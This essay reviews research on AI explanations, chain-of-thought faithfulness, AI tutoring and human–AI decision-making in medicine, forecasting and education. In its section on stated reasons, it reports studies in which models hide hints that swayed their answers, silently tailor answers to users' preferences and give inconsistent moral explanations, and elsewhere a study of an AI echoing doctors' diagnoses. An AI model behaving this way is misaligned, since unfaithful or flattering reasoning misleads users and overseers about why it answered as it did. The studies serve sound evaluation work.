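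Sometimes people need only the answer. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of them became unconditional on 20 November. Schoenfeld's limit on the error in the prime estimate, for example, is now a theorem, and anyone can use it without knowing what a theta lift is.

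The generalised hypothesis has similar uses in computing. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only if the generalised hypothesis was true. The guarantee now holds, and a programmer who relies on it gains nothing from understanding the proof.

In these cases, the proved statement is exactly the one people need, and they can confirm it independently. Understanding matters more when either condition fails.

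An answer without understanding is hard to transfer to other problems. Alpöge's five theorems cover the zeta function and a family of related functions, but not the many other functions mathematicians study that have their own versions of the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who understands the proof can look for the step that would fail for a different function and try to repair it. Alpöge expects the method to extend to some of these other functions. An AI might extend it without anyone understanding it, but each extension would then need its own search and its own check.

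Errors are also harder to notice. Lean can confirm that code proves a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement matches what they meant. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already examined the formal version. For a new theorem in a small field, only a few people may be able to judge this, and an AI may have written both the formal statement and the proof.

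Fields outside mathematics usually have nothing like Lean, so the best way to check an answer is often to examine the reasons behind it. When MAI-DxO suggested scurvy, the patient's gastric bypass and lack of fruit made the diagnosis plausible. A doctor told only "scurvy" would have found it harder to tell a good diagnosis from a wild guess.

Perhaps the greatest loss is the questions that nobody thinks to ask. In the 1970s Thurston proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some advised students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Thurston thought there was plenty left to do. He had published the proofs but not conveyed the way of thinking behind them, so others couldn't easily build on his work. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more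 time explaining his ideas, and many other mathematicians joined in and proved theorems of their own.

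## Testing whether an AI explanation is true and teaches the reader

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot why it advises going to hospital for a headache. It replies that a headache that becomes severe within a minute can mean bleeding around the brain. There are four separate things to test about this explanation:

1. **Correctness.** Headaches like that really can be a sign of bleeding.
2. **Faithfulness.** The sudden onset is what led the model to its advice. If the model was really responding to the patient's remark about being terrified of a brain bleed, the explanation is unfaithful, even though it is medically correct.
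3. **Better decisions.** Patients who read it go to hospital more often when they need to, and less often when they don't.
4. **Learning.** A year later, without the chatbot, the patient can still tell a sudden headache from one that builds up slowly.

An explanation can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. Asking readers whether they like an explanation can't replace any of the tests, because readers can enjoy a fluent explanation that is false or useless. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) pointed out that people found LLMs' explanations of the models' own answers convincing, although nobody knew whether the explanations described what the models had done.

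### Defining a concept and using it

A student who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so teachers treat a good definition as a sign of understanding. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same holds for AI. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly to judge whether something was an example, produce an example, or edit one.

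The researchers call the failure rate on these tasks the potemkin rate, after the fake villages a Russian minister is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. The rate was 0.55 for judging examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

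The 0.55 is double the models' actual error rate, about 28% on yes-or-no questions. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it so that 1 would equal guessing, which gets half of such questions wrong. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the doubling was meant to make the numbers look bigger. But the post mistakenly halves all three rates. The researchers doubled only the one for judging examples, and the models failed 40% of the time at producing and editing.

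The post's better objection is that nobody gave the test to people. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so we can't tell from the study how unusual the models are.

These models all date from early 2025 or before, and the evidence on newer ones is patchy. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), models had to explain and then choose strategies for competing sellers. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in roughly 30% of cases but chose it in only 1 of 135. Under one set of instructions, the newer GPT-5-mini described and chose the right strategy equally often (25.9% of cases), but under another it described the right strategy three times as often as it chose it. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), a study using the game Minecraft, found that the best models were rapidly getting better at applying what they know.

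Small models still show the problem clearly. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) used stories in which a character lacks some information, such as a shopper who can't know that the crisps in a sealed tube are mouldy. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what the character knew 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, so the model tended to predict that characters would act on facts they didn't have. Reminding the model what the character knew raised its score to 63.2%, so some of its errors came from not using knowledge it had.

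A correct general explanation is therefore only moderate evidence that the same AI will handle a particular case correctly. Readers can test this by asking the AI to apply the explanation to an example whose answer they already know.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test its faithfulness by adding a hint to a question. They might ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a note that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the note in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer.

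In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. These models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and the rate depended more on how developers had trained the model than on its size. When the hint was the user's own opinion, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. These percentages are rough because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

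Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Most people read only the answer, so they would usually miss the acknowledgement.

Reasoning can also mention a user's preference without recording a decision to follow it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, told 15 models about a user's leanings, for example that the user was politically conservative. They counted how often the answer followed the preference without the reasoning recording a decision to do so. If 50% of answers follow the preference and the reasoning records that decision in 60% of those, the count is the other 40% of those, or 20% of all answers.

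Silent tailoring was more common in all 15 models when the preference came from something the model had looked up, such as the user's emails, than when it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 3 to 21 percentage points. Instructing the models to say how each source had shaped the answer narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent tailoring became more common for preferences in the user's message. People who give an assistant access to their email can't rely on its reasoning to show whether it is telling them what they want to hear.

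A model's stated reasoning may also have little effect on its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how often the answer depended on a given step. For general-purpose models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary, though some models trained specifically to reason relied on their steps much more. An unnecessary step may still be a true report of the model's reasoning, since a person can have two good reasons for a conclusion and need only one.

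None of this makes explanations worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what it will do next. A model might say that a patient probably has heart disease, and explain why. The observer, another AI, then predicts the model's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

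(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation has cut the observer's error rate by a third, so it scores 33%. The 18 models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 family, scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also helped the observer more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model has some information about its own workings that an outsider lacks.

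But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, explaining that it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Nobody could have spotted this inconsistency from the explanation alone, but asking again with one detail changed exposed it.

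### Whether explanations help people decide

The most favourable recent result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. A control group had no AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diseases with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

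| Format | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | 95% interval | GPT-4's own accuracy | How often radiologists followed it when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 | 75% | 30.6% |
| Five possibilities | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 65% (first on list) | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 | 80% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning was the only format that clearly helped. The list of five diseases did badly, perhaps because it looked complete and discouraged doctors from considering others. Radiologists considered all three formats about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

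Spitzer and colleagues believe the step-by-step format worked because doctors could check the reasoning. MCML's *Medical Diagnoses* (2026), a summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, says the format made doctors more likely to recognise errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice just as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis.

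Some of the step-by-step format's advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 got one more case right out of 20 when it reasoned step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis. The format still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this, but it had no significant effect in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Those cases exclude some where the advice might have mattered most, so it is still unclear how much the explanation itself helped.

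In a study of skin disease led by researchers at MIT and elsewhere and published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, laypeople as well as doctors took part, and the laypeople judged whether a mole was cancerous. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), an LLM's explanation raised the laypeople's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong. A wrong answer without an explanation lowered it by 14.6%. If these are percentage points, the explained advice helps laypeople overall only if the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. The AI was right often enough in this study for them to benefit.

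The explanations also made laypeople more confident in their wrong answers. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This may be because a vague statement such as "the border looks irregular" fits many moles and gives a beginner nothing specific to disagree with.

Primary care doctors, who had the harder task of naming the possible skin diseases, were much less likely to accept a wrong explanation. The AI's answer alone improved their accuracy by 25.8%, and an answer with an LLM explanation improved it by 17.7%. Zewe says doctors did best with no explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did help doctors match their confidence more closely to their accuracy.

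AI explanations can also mislead people with relevant experience outside medicine. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 people screened proposals for a social innovation prize. A bare AI recommendation improved their decisions. Adding a written justification made them follow the AI more but didn't improve their decisions, because they rejected more proposals that an expert panel would have put through. In an earlier paper on the experiment, Jacqueline Lane and colleagues (2024) reported that evaluators with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without. On criteria that called for personal judgement, evaluators followed justified recommendations 12 points more often than bare ones.

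Rejection may be especially easy to justify, because almost any early proposal has a weakness that an LLM can describe persuasively. Evaluators also rarely find out what happened to the ideas they rejected.

### Why a persuasive explanation helps and harms

Most of these results make sense if an explanation can either make people follow the AI more or help them tell its good answers from its bad ones. The invented example below shows how many of 100 yes-or-no questions a person would get right with each of three kinds of advice.

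| | Answer only | Persuasive explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when it is right | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Follows the AI when it is wrong | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| Right answers if the AI gets 80 right | 74 | 76 | 86 |
| Right answers if the AI gets 60 right | 68 | 62 | 82 |

The persuasive explanation helps slightly with the better AI and does harm with the worse one, though it affects the reader the same way in both cases. An LLM can defend a right or a wrong answer equally fluently, so the reader can't use fluency to tell which it is. A checkable explanation helps with both AIs because it gives the reader a reason to reject some of the wrong answers.

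In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income, with advice from GPT-4o. Adding a neutral explanation made people follow the AI more often, but no style of explanation changed their accuracy. Reliance on wrong answers rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Instructing GPT-4o to be extremely persuasive made people slower, and they followed it less than the neutral version, perhaps because the exaggeration put them off.

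Whether a reader can check an explanation depends on what the reader already knows. Orson Xu, who led the skin study, told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and compare the explanation with their training, whereas laypeople use it to form an opinion. A doctor can check the claim "this mole has an irregular border" against the picture, but for someone who doesn't know how irregular a harmless mole can be, it is just a reason to agree. In the study, the people who did worst without AI also deferred to it most, so bad explanations most easily misled the readers who stood to gain most from good ones.

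### Whether people learn from an AI tutor

Unlike these experiments, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested what people could do after losing the AI. Almost 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey practised maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a tutoring version of it, or only their books and notes. The tutoring version had hints written by teachers and instructions not to give away answers. All the students then sat an exam without AI.

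| | Practice score compared with books only | Exam score compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | about the same |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often asked for the answer, so they got more practice problems right but did less of the thinking. They learned less and didn't notice. The tutoring version's hints prevented this harm but produced no measurable learning beyond what students got from their books. Students who used it wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. Practice results and students' own opinions were therefore misleading measures of learning.

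Two other trials compared AI with human teaching, and AI came out slightly or clearly ahead. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor. Half of the students had the topics the other way round, so differences between students or an easier topic couldn't explain the result. The classes were a demanding comparison because students solved problems in groups with expert help. The students still learned more than twice as much with the AI, typically in less time. The researchers had given the AI worked solutions in advance and told it to reveal one step at a time. Students took the tests straight after each lesson, so the trial didn't measure how much they remembered later.

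In a 2025 trial by Google and the education company Eedi, 165 pupils at British secondary schools got help with maths by text message, from either a human tutor or Google's LearnLM model. Pupils tutored by LearnLM went on to solve a new problem on the next topic by themselves 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those tutored by people. Human tutors read every LearnLM message before pupils saw it, and approved about three quarters with little or no change. With so few pupils, the 5.5-point lead could easily be luck, but the trial shows that supervised AI can teach at least roughly as well as people do by text.

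These trials suggest that how the AI explains matters more than whether it explains. The ordinary chatbot in Turkey gave a full solution to anyone who asked, while the successful tutors made students attempt the next step first. A person using a general chatbot can get some of the same benefit by asking for a hint instead of the answer, although many people lack the self-discipline to do this when they are tired.

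### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

People already know how to teach school maths. A harder test is whether an AI can teach people something no human knows. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays far better than any person but can't explain its moves in words.

Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that people could learn. They compared the program's internal activity when it considered a good line of play with its activity for a worse one, and extracted the patterns that separated the two as candidate concepts.

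The researchers then discarded concepts that were unlikely to be new or useful. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and checked whether this version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether it fitted AlphaZero's games better than games by strong human players.

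Four top grandmasters tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. Some of AlphaZero's moves went against ordinary chess principles, such as by giving up material for a long-term advantage that was hard to see.

The study had four players and no comparison group, so practice or easier puzzles could account for some of the improvement. It also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so it didn't show that the grandmasters won more games afterwards. But they had to solve the new puzzles without help, a harder test than most studies of AI explanations use. They learned from well-chosen examples of AlphaZero's moves, with no written explanation that could have persuaded them of something false. It probably helped that they were experts who could work out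 for themselves why a strange move was good.

### How well human experts explain

Human experts would also fail some of these tests. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but said they had chosen on quality. None mentioned the position, much as AI models often don't mention a planted hint.

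Experts may leave out most of what they do, even when they are trying to teach it. Richard Clark and colleagues (2012) asked trauma surgeons to describe an emergency operation on an artery, then compared their descriptions with a full list of steps drawn up through detailed interviews. The surgeons left out roughly 70% of the decisions. Much of a skilled person's knowledge has become automatic. The nurses who could spot infections in newborn babies, for example, couldn't at first say how they did it.

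Knowing more can also make it harder to see what beginners find difficult. Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino (2003) called this the expert blind spot. They found that trainee teachers who knew more advanced mathematics were more likely to think pupils would find equations easier than word problems. Beginners in algebra tend to do better on word problems, which they can often solve with common sense.

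People also overrate their ability to explain things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood everyday objects such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how each one worked. Most lowered their ratings after trying. Rozenblit and Keil called this false confidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Matthew Fisher and Keil (2016) found it in educated people too: graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subject.

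Wright reports that the innovation-prize researchers think AI explanations can produce the same illusion in people who read them. Readers can easily check for it with Rozenblit and Keil's method. After reading an explanation from a chatbot or a specialist, they can close it and write down from memory how the thing works. If they get stuck, they can ask about that part next.

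## Choosing between the expert, the AI and the two together

Combining an expert's judgement with an AI's can be more accurate than relying on either alone, but it can also be less accurate than following the better of the two. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people did several tasks with advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either managed alone.

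### When averaging two estimates helps

Suppose an expert and an AI both estimate what a house will sell for, and neither tends to be too high or too low. The expert's errors have standard deviation σ₁, the AI's have standard deviation σ₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ.

If the errors on one house are e₁ and e₂, the error of the plain average is (e₁ + e₂)/2, and its square is (e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂)/4. Over many houses, e₁² averages σ₁², e₂² averages σ₂² and e₁e₂ averages ρσ₁σ₂. The average squared error, or variance, is therefore

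(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂) / 4.

Suppose an expert has a typical error of 1 (in units of £10,000, say) and an AI has a typical error of 0.8, which gives the AI alone an error variance of 0.64. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.3, the average of their two estimates has a variance of (1 + 0.64 + 0.48)/4 = 0.53, which is better than the AI alone. If ρ is 0.8, the variance is (1 + 0.64 + 1.28)/4 = 0.73, which is worse.

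A plain average gives the expert as much weight as the more accurate AI. If the expert instead gets a weight of w and the AI 1 − w, the variance is w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂. This is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which gives

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Variance of plain average | Best weight for the expert | Variance with best weights |
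|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 39% | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 34% | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 24% | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0% | 0.64 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the expert's estimate is the AI's estimate plus unrelated noise, so it should get no weight. This could happen if both work from the same sales records and the expert reads them less consistently. In general, the less accurate of the two stops being useful when the correlation reaches the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, which here is 0.8/1.

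Research on forecasting fits the formula. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), adding a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can improve a combined forecast more than adding a stronger one who makes the same errors. For example, Bridgewater's AI was less accurate than market prices, but combining its forecasts with those prices gave better predictions than the prices alone. Finding the best weights for an expert and an AI requires a record of how accurate both were on the same cases. Without one, a plain average is reasonable if they seem about equally accurate.

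### When to overrule a yes-or-no answer

When a person overrules an AI on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the AI is right in a share a of all cases, and the person overrules it in a share d and is right in a share q of those. Each good decision to overrule gains a correct answer and each bad one loses one, so the final accuracy is

a + dq − d(1 − q) = a + d(2q − 1).

Overruling therefore pays only if q is above one half, the same rule that applied to Professor Glotz's broken leg.

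A person can meet this condition even if they are less accurate than the AI overall. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and a doctor gets 80, with unrelated errors. They will disagree on about 26 cases, and the doctor will be right in eight of them. If the doctor overrules the AI every time they disagree, accuracy falls to 80%. If the doctor overrules it in six of those eight cases and in only three of the 18 where the AI is right, accuracy rises to 93%.

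The threshold of one half assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should overrule the AI's "no tumour" whenever the chance of a tumour is above 10%.

Asking a second person can also settle a disagreement between a person and an AI. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that the first person and the AI decide separately, and that the second person decides only if they disagree. With the figures above and unrelated errors, the first person and the AI are both right in 72% of cases. In another 6.4%, the AI is wrong but both people are right, and in 14.4%, the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. The method is therefore right in 92.8% of cases, compared with 90% for the AI alone and 89.6% for a majority vote of three people. It needs an average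 of 1.26 people per case, while the majority vote needs 2.32 even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree.

Berger and colleagues then tested the method on six real datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and whether defendants would be arrested again. It beat the three-person majority by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, but it never beat the AI alone. People and the AI made many of the same mistakes, and in most of the datasets the AI was already much more accurate than the people. The method is still useful where the law or a hospital's rules require a person to approve every decision. The patient whose doctor diagnosed migraine and whose chatbot flagged a possible bleed can get the second person's vote by going to hospital.

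### What happened when people and AI worked together

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain why AI advice helped more with birds than with hotel reviews.

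Most of that AI was older technology. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, and leaving out the most unusual ones reduced the shortfall to 0.20. People who were better than the AI gained little from using it, so the benefit to strong performers in the 2024 review may not apply to LLMs.

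Combinations did better in the newer analysis when people and AI did different parts of the work. For example, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish breast screening trial with almost 106,000 women. An AI sorted the mammograms by risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest and one read the rest. This found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every mammogram, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The trial didn't test the AI alone, so we can't tell from it whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

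Schoenegger and Park (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people six forecasting questions. Some could consult an LLM instructed to forecast well, and others an LLM instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. Both groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Excluding one question with an unusually large effect, the gains were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. With only six questions, the size of the gain is uncertain.

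People can also help LLMs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a study in which LLMs' forecasts became 17% to 28% more accurate after the LLMs were given the median human forecast. Averaging the human and LLM forecasts was even more accurate. In a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts, mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only LLMs. The people were less accurate individually, but their mistakes were more varied.

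How people use the AI may matter as well. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) studied 78 people in 26 teams, 14 of which had an LLM. Some participants adopted its answer, some used it to check their own guess, and others reasoned back and forth with it. The paper concludes that people's own abilities predicted their accuracy better than the model's test scores did. But participants chose their own way of working, so the study can't show that teaching them a different one would help.

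Good Judgment recommends combining superforecasters with AI, and its chief executive, Warren Hatch, expects people to stay useful when data are sparse and conditions are changing. A large field experiment in retail seems to conflict with his view. According to *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), AI alone predicted demand best over short periods with high uncertainty, while people improved the forecasts in stable conditions over longer periods. Hatch and the experiment's findings could both be right, because a shop can have plenty of past sales data even when next week's demand is hard to predict. The same paper mentions a bakery where AI made forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but sales fell.

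The table shows average or typical scores on written cases in two trials with doctors. Both trials used the same cases, marking scheme and model (GPT-4).

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot, 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Collaborative version, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Collaborative version, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% |

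The gain from the ordinary chatbot was too small to distinguish from luck. In the later trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors pasted each case into a customised system that compared its reasoning with theirs. Their scores clearly improved, but they still didn't beat the AI. (The AI's score is 90% in the paper's abstract but 87% in its results section.) The better system probably explains some of the difference between the trials, but these doctors were also more used to AI. In this trial, 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one.

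The benefit also depends on the task. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. GPT-4 improved their scores by 6.5 percentage points, though they took about two minutes longer per case. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled two trials and found an average gain of 4.9 points. They calculated that the effect in a new setting could range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, so a hospital can't assume it will get the average.

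In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced software developers 246 tasks on their own projects and randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

METR (2026) began repeating the experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true saving is larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks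 where developers had expected AI to help substantially. This supports METR's explanation, because developers were most likely to hold back those tasks.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning questions with tempting wrong answers. In a classic question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some of the questions incorrectly.

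In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Across all three experiments, people accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Orland's *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its answers were wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback did not remove the effect.

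Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. But on these figures, access to the chatbot improved overall accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than 37.5% of the time. Relying on a good chatbot may therefore be sensible on average, even though people will get some questions wrong that they would have got right alone.

People also reject good advice. Those judging the hotel reviews would have gained four points by always agreeing with the AI. The doctors using the ordinary chatbot scored far below the chatbot itself, though some may never have seen its best answer because they asked the wrong question. Telling people to be more sceptical would make them reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones. They need a way to tell the two apart, and Spitzer and colleagues found with radiologists that the format of the advice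 can help.

### When a second opinion is an echo

An AI that has seen the user's answer may simply agree with it. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view. Even so, when the doctor answered first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. The figure was only 3% when the AI answered first and its list was compared with diagnoses that doctors had reached unaided. The sample had just 29 cases of each kind, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

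In the averaging formula, such agreement raises ρ and makes the second opinion less valuable. The user may also mistake the agreement for confirmation. An easy precaution is for the user to get the AI's answer in a new conversation before mentioning their own. It also helps to write down their own answer before reading the AI's, since people are also influenced by what they have just read.

The same problem affects groups whose members all consult one model. If n people's errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Suppose 100 forecasters' errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.1, so the variance for their average is 0.11. If they all start using the same LLM, and this lowers each person's variance to 0.7 but raises the correlation to 0.6, the variance for the average rises to 0.42. The group's average forecast is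 then much less accurate, even though each forecaster is more accurate.

Discussion doesn't fix this if everyone starts with the same model's answer. The survey of LLM forecasting reports that groups of different models became more accurate by deliberating, but groups of identical models did not. An organisation could use several models, or collect people's forecasts before they consult a model.

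### Whether people lose their skill

An expert who relies on AI may become worse at working without it, and so worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 specialists who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Before their clinics introduced an AI that highlights possible growths, the specialists found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% when working without the AI. The study compared different patients at different times, so something else may have caused the fall.

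Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. A fall as steep as the Polish one would be just outside the margin of error, although the two studies counted different growths. The less experienced doctors showed no lasting loss or gain either, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the final period.

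Loss of skill is a reasonable worry, but the evidence that it happens to specialists is weak. There is stronger evidence for students, including the exam results of Turkish pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot. A workplace can guard against skill loss by having staff do some cases without AI and tracking their results.

### Novices and experts

Novices have more to gain from a good AI than experts do. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested 28 doctors on five cases. Specialists in blood diseases did better than the other doctors at first, but not significantly better after everyone had seen an LLM's suggestions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies, also found that junior staff benefited more than senior staff.

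Colonoscopy is a partial exception. In Norway, AI raised the less experienced doctors' detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% and made no clear difference for the others. But *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, found almost the opposite. It used the same AI product and the same definition of an expert (more than 1,000 colonoscopies). The experts' detection rate rose from 47.3% to 59.9% while the others had no significant gain, so experience alone doesn't reliably predict who will benefit.

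Experience offers some protection against bad AI advice. Sánchez reports an experiment in which radiologists assessed mammograms with an AI that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8%, and even the most experienced only 45.5%. In another trial, training doctors in how AI works did not stop it from misleading them.

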